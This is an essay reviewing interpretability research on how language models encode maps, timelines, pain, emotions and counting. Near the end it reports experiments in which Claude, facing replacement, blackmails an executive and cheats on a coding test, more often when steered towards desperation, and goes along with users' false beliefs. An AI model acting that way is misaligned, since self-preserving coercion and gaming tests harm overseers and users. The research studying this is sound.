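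But the contrast between word associations and the world is less sharp than this debate suggests, because the associations partly reflect how the world is arranged. Word2vec's vectors summarise about 100 billion words of news, so they are not superficial. The words that surround a place name depend on the local language, the weather and the neighbouring countries, so a good summary of those words contains a rough map. If word associations explain a map found inside a model, they show how the model could have learned it, but the map can still be accurate and the model could still use it as a map.

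Tests that leave out whole regions might distinguish a map from a set of labels. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average. For Llama, the R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

The longitude result is weaker evidence against a usable map than it seems, because even a model that encoded a perfect globe would fail this test. Suppose a model's vectors were exact positions on a globe, so that a point on the equator at longitude λ had the coordinates cos λ and sin λ. A linear probe trained on points spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees east would learn a formula of about 90 − 73·cos λ. For a point at 100 degrees west, that formula gives 103 degrees east, almost on the opposite side of the world. Latitude doesn't wrap round, so the failure there is better evidence against a usable map.

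Leaving out a country, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, is a more reasonable test because the probe is still trained on the surrounding countries. The models partly succeeded at this test, but Barenholtz did not try it with static embeddings, so nobody knows how much of that success word associations could reproduce.

Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one period at a time. The R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for word2vec and −0.27 for the article vectors. For the three middle periods, Llama's median errors were between 97 and 133 years, and GloVe's were between 156 and 183. The transformers' advantage is modest, but it is the kind one would expect if they contained a timeline. The largest transformer Barenholtz tested had seven billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so their advantage may be greater.

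### Pain

Researchers have made similar arguments about internal states. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations and neutral facts. One pain sentence describes a knife slicing into a finger, and one fear sentence describes footsteps coming closer. Every sentence ended with "I feel:". In each of 25 open models, they subtracted the average hidden state of the controls from that of the pain sentences, then removed the directions in which the controls varied most. They used the resulting direction to score how strongly a text involves pain.

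The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. Guessing gives 0.5. Barenholtz applied the same recipe to averaged word vectors:

| Source of the score | AUC, freely worded sentences | AUC, sentences from a fixed template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best surface-word classifier, from an independent review | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Static embeddings | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
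| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

With static embeddings, too, injuries described as painless scored well below painful ones. But static embeddings were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), which all the language models separated.

Tagliabue and colleagues had also argued that their pain direction is specific to pain, because its cosine similarity with their fear direction averaged only 0.12. They later showed that much of this separation came from subtracting the fear sentences when constructing the pain direction but not the fear direction. When they built both directions from the same neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58. In static embeddings, the similarity rose from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61, so the same pattern appears without a language model.

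In a revision dated 31 October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own tests of static embeddings and reported where these fall short of language models. They scored 420 short conversations at the point where the model was about to reply. Conversations in which the user attacked or pressured the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above average, and those in which the user was suffering scored 0.60 below it, a gap of 1.03. In the four sets of static embeddings they tested, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. The pain directions from the two kinds of sentence were also more similar in the language models, with a cosine of 0.61, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 in the static embeddings.

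They conclude that statistical correlations between words cannot account for these properties. This is fair for averaged word vectors, but it doesn't extend to the statistics of text in general. In written dialogue, people often respond to an insult with hurt, and to news of a friend's kidney stone with sympathy or advice. A network that predicts replies well would learn this difference from its training text. That would also explain the otherwise odd result that conversations about a user's physical pain had the lowest pain scores of all 21 types.

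Tagliabue and colleagues' follow-up tests fit this explanation. The gap was still 0.98 when they swapped the roles, so that the assistant made the attacks and the user was about to reply. It was at least as large when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. But it shrank to about a fifth, on a slightly different measure, when they presented each scenario as a line spoken by one character in a book to another. The score therefore seems to follow whoever is about to speak. The researchers consider these tests exploratory because they can't tell how fully the models adopted the characters.

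### Emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. Because the stories never name the emotion, one might expect the vector to represent the concept and not the word.

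Barenholtz tested this reasoning on 709 stories about 12 emotions. The original stories weren't available, so a Qwen model wrote these to the same instructions. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on story topics absent from the training data. They assigned 41–51% of the stories to the right emotion, compared with 8% for random guessing. The static vector for the emotion word alone achieved an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

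A story that avoids a banned word can still contain the words that usually accompany it. In one of Claude's stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is about to be arrested. The same holds for text that people wrote without such a ban. In a collection of Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01. But Barenholtz ran no language model on Claude's stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a model would do.

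Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, report emotional directions that carry over to eight collections of human writing in several languages, from German plays to Hindi short stories. Their linear probes' average accuracy, calculated separately for the English and non-English collections, was 39–47%, depending on the model. Barenholtz's word vectors were about as accurate, but the texts and sets of emotions were different, so static word vectors would have to be tested on the same texts to find out which method is more accurate.

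Sofroniew and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Their emotion vectors vary mainly in pleasantness and intensity, as people's ratings of emotions do, and they write that a simple embedding model might well show the same structure. Their better evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ by a single word or number. In one pair, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. Early layers showed no clear difference between the doses. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, and the difference was largest just before Claude answered. In another pair, a user says that a marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the later layers still differed between the two prompts during the party description.

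### Tests that a claim should pass

Prompts like these are informative because of how averaging works. If a text has n words, its average static vector scores (w_1·v + … + w_n·v)/n on a direction v. Replacing word a with word b changes the score by

(b·v − a·v)/n

whatever the other words are. Changing 1,000 to 8,000 must therefore have exactly the same effect in a sentence about milligrams of Tylenol as in an equally long sentence about steps walked. If a model's "terrified" score rises in the first sentence and not in the second, no average of word vectors can be responsible. Reordering the words is an even simpler test. "The cup is left of the book" and "the book is left of the cup" have the same average, so only something that processes word order can tell where the cup is. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, report that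 probes can read the positions of objects in an artificial dataset, a property that the names of the objects alone would not reveal.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran a test of this kind on pain by redirecting insults from the model to the user, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51 standard deviations, about half the amount by which the original insults had raised it above neutral conversations, while the fear score fell by only about 0.2. Part of the drop could be because users who insult themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the pain score anyway.

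The choice of data can also create a finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, could decode latitude and longitude from all 17 models they examined, which had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. But in a representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept were only about a third as selective on new examples as on those used to choose them, and for several concepts they did worse than neurons chosen for made-up concepts. The selection rule also affected which neurons appeared to encode numbers. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with a number found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. A more flexible rule also found neurons in every model that respond most to a particular middle value.

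A probe can pass a test on held-out examples and still be misleading. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including emotions that the speaker hid or never expressed. On new artificial dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

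Barenholtz proposes that every decoding result should come with a static baseline on the same items, and that researchers should report both the size of a model's advantage and what it consists of. Together with the other controls, this suggests a practical standard:

| Test | Explanation it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Static embeddings of the same texts, with article vectors where names are ambiguous | Fixed word associations are enough |
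| A predictor that knows only the group, such as the country or century | The probe only sorts items into groups |
| Whole groups left out, with their neighbours kept in | The probe learned the map from its own training labels |
| The same words in a new order, or the same change of word in different sentences | Any average of word vectors |
| Shuffled labels, and separate data for choosing layers and neurons | Chance and selective reporting |
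| Ordinary documents | Quirks of text written for the experiment |

The tests are easy to run, and most need no access to a model's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark's map partly passes some of them. The emotion vectors do well on tests that change a single word or number, which is better evidence than the ban on naming the emotion. Passing every test would show that a model combines words into something like the situation they describe, but the model could still have learned to do this from the statistics of its corpus alone. To show that the model also uses the information, researchers would have to change its hidden states and observe the effect.

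### Pain and emotion vectors as signs of inner states

We would expect a good language model to contain a pain direction whether or not it has any state resembling pain, so finding one is little evidence of such a state. People write constantly about pain and emotion, and a model can't predict that writing well without distinguishing painful situations from others. The direction was about as clear in models without instruction training as in those with it, so it probably comes from predicting human text. A table of word vectors, to which few people would attribute pain, also contains a fairly good pain direction.

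None of this shows that models lack inner states, as Barenholtz also points out, but decoding provides almost no evidence either way. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person experiencing an emotion, and their main evidence is that changing the vectors changes what Claude does. They found no sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text, including the emotions of users and fictional characters, although the model could still recover what a character felt from earlier tokens.

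In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They describe the vectors as abstract representations of what emotion words mean. They argue that the same emotion produces different brain activity in people on different occasions, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than like fear. This argument is not decisive, because averaging over hundreds of stories would produce a consistent vector even if individual instances varied widely.

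Goldenberg and Gross give a clearer requirement in their other argument. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and changes their motivation, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion representations reorganised its processing in a comparable, sustained way. They say this doesn't happen in Claude because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. Even with a fixed structure, the attention weights vary with the text, so researchers could measure whether a more active "afraid" vector concentrates attention on the threatening parts of a document and whether the effect persists after the threat has passed.

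## Do models compute with the shapes they inherit?

Knowing where a shape came from doesn't tell us whether the model uses it. A model may compute with a circle that comes straight from word counts. It may also do a calculation without using the circle that seems suited to it, even when that circle stands out in every plot.

To find out, researchers change a model's hidden states and watch the output. They can remove part of a hidden state (ablation), replace that part with the same part from another prompt (patching), or add a chosen vector to the hidden state (steering).

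### The dispute over hierarchy

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) work within the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. They explain the geometry of hierarchies by its usefulness. If the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that specifies the kind of animal, the model can change "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal".

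For a concept vector ℓ, the test of this is

cos(ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, ℓ_parent)

which is zero if the refinement is perpendicular to the parent. In Gemma 2B, the values cluster near zero for true pairs, such as bird and animal, and lie well away from it when a random concept replaces the parent. The vectors that Nava and Wyart built from co-occurrence alone behave in the same way, although even these noiseless vectors are not exactly perpendicular.

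Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data can give similar results. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose every word has a vector of length one that is perpendicular to all the others, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Suppose also that a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and that 20 of the 100 animal words are birds. The dot product of "bird" and "animal" is then 20 × (1/20) × (1/100) = 0.01, and the dot product of "animal" with itself is also 0.01, so "bird" minus "animal" is perpendicular to "animal". If 100 vehicle words replace the animal words, the cosine between "bird" minus "vehicle" and "vehicle" is −0.41. No bird is closer to another bird than to a truck, and these vectors pass the test only because the birds are a subset of the animals.

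So the test is weak evidence for any theory of why the pattern exists. Nava and Wyart's other comparison, which checks whether broad splits come before fine ones, is harder to pass, since words with shuffled vectors do much worse on it. But neither test measures whether the model uses the pattern. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second claim goes a little beyond their evidence. They showed that function isn't needed to explain the pattern, but it may also have contributed in Gemma.

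The arrangement of the unembeddings affects the model's token scores, whatever produced it. Adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes the score of each token t by v·u_t, where u_t is the token's unembedding. If v points from the unembedding of "bird" to that of "fish" and is perpendicular to the average unembedding of the animal words, the average score of those words stays the same. Nava and Wyart report no interventions that could show whether Gemma ever moves its hidden states in this way.

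### Counting characters on a curve

The best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from a study of how models predict line breaks. Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model has to track the number of characters in the current line, the line width and whether the next word will fit, even though its input is tokens, not characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

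Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages lay on a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe can read the count from the hidden states after an early layer with an R² of 0.985, even though Claude doesn't store the count along a straight line.

The curve gives the counts more room. On a straight line, 150 positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. It also lets the model compare two counts. Suppose that a count of i lies at angle ωi on a circle, and a line width of k at angle ωk. An attention head can turn the first circle by a fixed angle ωε and then take the dot product, which gives

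cos[ω(i + ε − k)]

This is largest when ε characters remain, however wide the line is. If the model represented the count and the width as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing along the line instead of peaking near the end.

Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of its heads work this way. They turn the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified the line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

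Interventions confirm that Claude uses the curve. Ablating the curve's six dimensions in an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for other counts. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude broke the line.

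This curve is inherited in a looser sense than the circle of months. Counting helps the model predict the corpus, but no table of word pairs contains the count, so Claude's attention heads construct the curve again on every line. The sum of the outputs of five first-layer heads estimates the count with an R² of 0.93, although most of the individual outputs hardly curve. Using eleven heads over two layers raises the R² to 0.97.

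The curve also has ripples like those in the timelines of years, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to word counts and Modell and colleagues attribute to computation. Gurnee and colleagues found that ripples appear whenever many points, each similar only to its near neighbours, have to share a few dimensions. So we can't tell from the ripples alone which explanation is right.

### Adding months in base 10

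*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model that can turn one curve to line it up with another might instead find the answer by turning the circle of months six steps. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic do something similar, but Llama-3.1-8B does not.

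They tested Llama on questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, and on plain sums. When the number to add was no more than one full cycle, Llama got 82% of the months, 92% of the weekdays and 97% of the hours right. For each task, they searched for a set of at most 16 directions that they could patch with predictable results. If they patched the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, the answer should become December. This worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, because the network had begun to combine the month with the number. Plain addition followed the same pattern in the same layer.

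Patching between tasks showed that that layer computes an ordinary sum, even for months. When the researchers patched the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. When they patched the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, Llama answered 14 or, oddly, 114. Patches in this direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.

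The number 14 rules out the circle of months as the place where the addition happens, because 14 and 2 are the same point on it. Llama instead represents the sum on several circles with other periods:

| Period of the circle | Position of 14 | Position of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (the months) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 14 | 2 |

Feucht and colleagues also found circles with periods of 50 and 100. They trained probes for these circles on plain sums and used them to steer answers about months. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change July to June, and such interventions usually worked. However, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so later layers may also use other directions.

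About 28 of the neurons in layer 18, or 0.2%, do most of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups by period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without those two, Llama's probabilities spread from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

The two-step method also explains some of Llama's mistakes, most of which occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle. Llama got some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. Patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time on these questions, so Llama had often done the addition and then failed to convert the result to a month.

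In this task, the circle of months seems to represent the months in the question and the answer, but the model doesn't seem to use it for the arithmetic between them. Probes found the circle at the name of the starting month in every layer. At the end of the question, where the model adds, they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The probes searched only the five leading principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the sum becomes a month, and the circle may matter there. They tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards.

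Llama's method still relies on inherited shapes, though not the expected ones. It uses periods of 2, 5 and 10, which Fu and colleagues also found in number embeddings and in the corpus. Llama apparently reuses its mechanism for numbers to answer questions about the calendar.

### Steering along the curve

Once the circle of answers has formed, it does affect the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied layer 28 of the same Llama model, ten layers after the addition. They averaged the hidden states for each correct answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, this second curve is also a loop, because Llama gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

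They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. This happens because the straight line cuts across the circle. Between days three apart, such as Tuesday and Friday, its midpoint is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others.

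To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues added up their distances from the curve of normal outputs. They also compared distances between answers in the hidden states with distances along the output curve:

| Task | Unnaturalness, steering along the curve | Unnaturalness, straight line | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
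| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. This comparison favours the curve somewhat, because the researchers fitted it through the average hidden states for the days in between. A path from Tuesday to Friday that passes through the typical hidden state for Wednesday will produce "Wednesday" on the way. A path of short straight segments through the same averages would be a stricter baseline, because it would test whether the smooth curve between them matters. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays behave like seven separate states, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

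A test in the other direction is less open to this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the curve of hidden states. The states they found followed that curve fairly well for weekdays, months and letters, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

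The method also worked on shapes that came from the prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment in which unrelated words take positions on a grid, fitted a surface to the hidden states and steered along it. They could move the predicted position vertically with little effect on its horizontal position, and vice versa. The model's predictions therefore depended on this particular grid, which training text can't have supplied.

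### The arrangement and effects of emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested both the arrangement of Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors and their effects. The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of their variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and roughly tracks intensity. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with pleasantness ratings and the second at 0.66 with intensity ratings. The vectors for fear and anxiety lie close together, as do those for joy and excitement. The static-embedding baselines suggest that text alone could account for this layout.

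To test the vectors' effects, the researchers first asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, enough to cut a 50% chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated strongly with how well the vector's natural activation had predicted Claude's preferences (r = 0.85).

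The vectors also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model for this test because the released one recognised the test too often. In another test, Claude has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution could. It can cheat by checking a few numbers and using a formula that works only for evenly spaced lists.

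| Steering, at 5% of the hidden state's typical length | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Over seven programming tasks of this kind, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example, Claude cheated when steered towards "desperate" but showed no sign of desperation in its writing. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to go along with a user's false beliefs, and steering away from them made it harsher.

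These results show that the individual directions matter, but they are weaker evidence that the two-dimensional layout matters. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, although the two are far apart in pleasantness. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength Claude exposed the affair to the whole company instead, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to extreme anger disrupting Claude's planning. Strong steering may also push the hidden states into regions that normal text never reaches, as moving in a straight line between weekdays does.

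The researchers caution against concluding from these effects that Claude feels emotions. People usually have emotions only from their own point of view, whereas Claude uses the same vectors for every speaker and character. Claude also has no heartbeat or hormones for an emotion to change.

### Why a textual origin allows influence

A representation's origin in the training text often explains why it affects what the model does, though people sometimes treat the two as rival explanations. In novels and news reports, desperate people take risks and break rules more often than calm ones. A model that represents a character's desperation can better predict what the character will do next, so training adjusts the later layers to respond to that representation. Those layers respond in the same way when the model writes the part of an AI assistant.

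Sofroniew and colleagues' results fit this account. The emotion vectors' activity just before a reply was similar in the original model and the version trained as an assistant, with correlations of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally charged ones. The training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" less active. The researchers applied the same vectors to both versions, so this comparison can't show whether training changed the directions that represent these emotions.

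A more general reason is that training adjusts each part of the hidden state only according to its effect on predictions. A shape that training has produced is therefore probably useful for something, or is a by-product of something useful. But it need not be useful for the task a researcher is studying. For instance, the circle of months may help Llama predict "ski" after "December" but contribute nothing to adding 6 and 8.

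### When a concept has no single direction

Many methods for studying or controlling models assume one direction per concept. This assumption works reasonably well for a quality that a text can have more or less of, at least over a limited range. It fails in several ways when the concept lies on a curve.

If a model represents the months as a circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. The twelve steps add up to zero, so averaging them gives no general direction for "one month later". On an open curve, the average step points straight from one end to the other, so steering along it leaves the curve. A linear probe won't reveal this problem because it can fit a curved representation well, as it did for Claude's character count (R² = 0.985).

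Sparse dictionary methods, which describe a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large collection, have a different problem because they cut the curve into pieces. In Claude, ten features covered the character count, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Each feature accurately describes part of the curve, but a list of them hides how the curve turns, which is what makes the calculation work. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic descriptions of such features in open models often miss their role in counting.

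Fitting the whole curve avoids these problems, but so far researchers have needed to know the order of the concepts in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit curves for weekdays and ages, but they don't yet know how to do so for flattery or the refusal of harmful requests, which may not lie on a single curve. Even a well-fitted curve may be the wrong one to edit. Changing how Llama adds months requires editing the number circles in layer 18, because the circle of months at the end of the question appears only after the addition.
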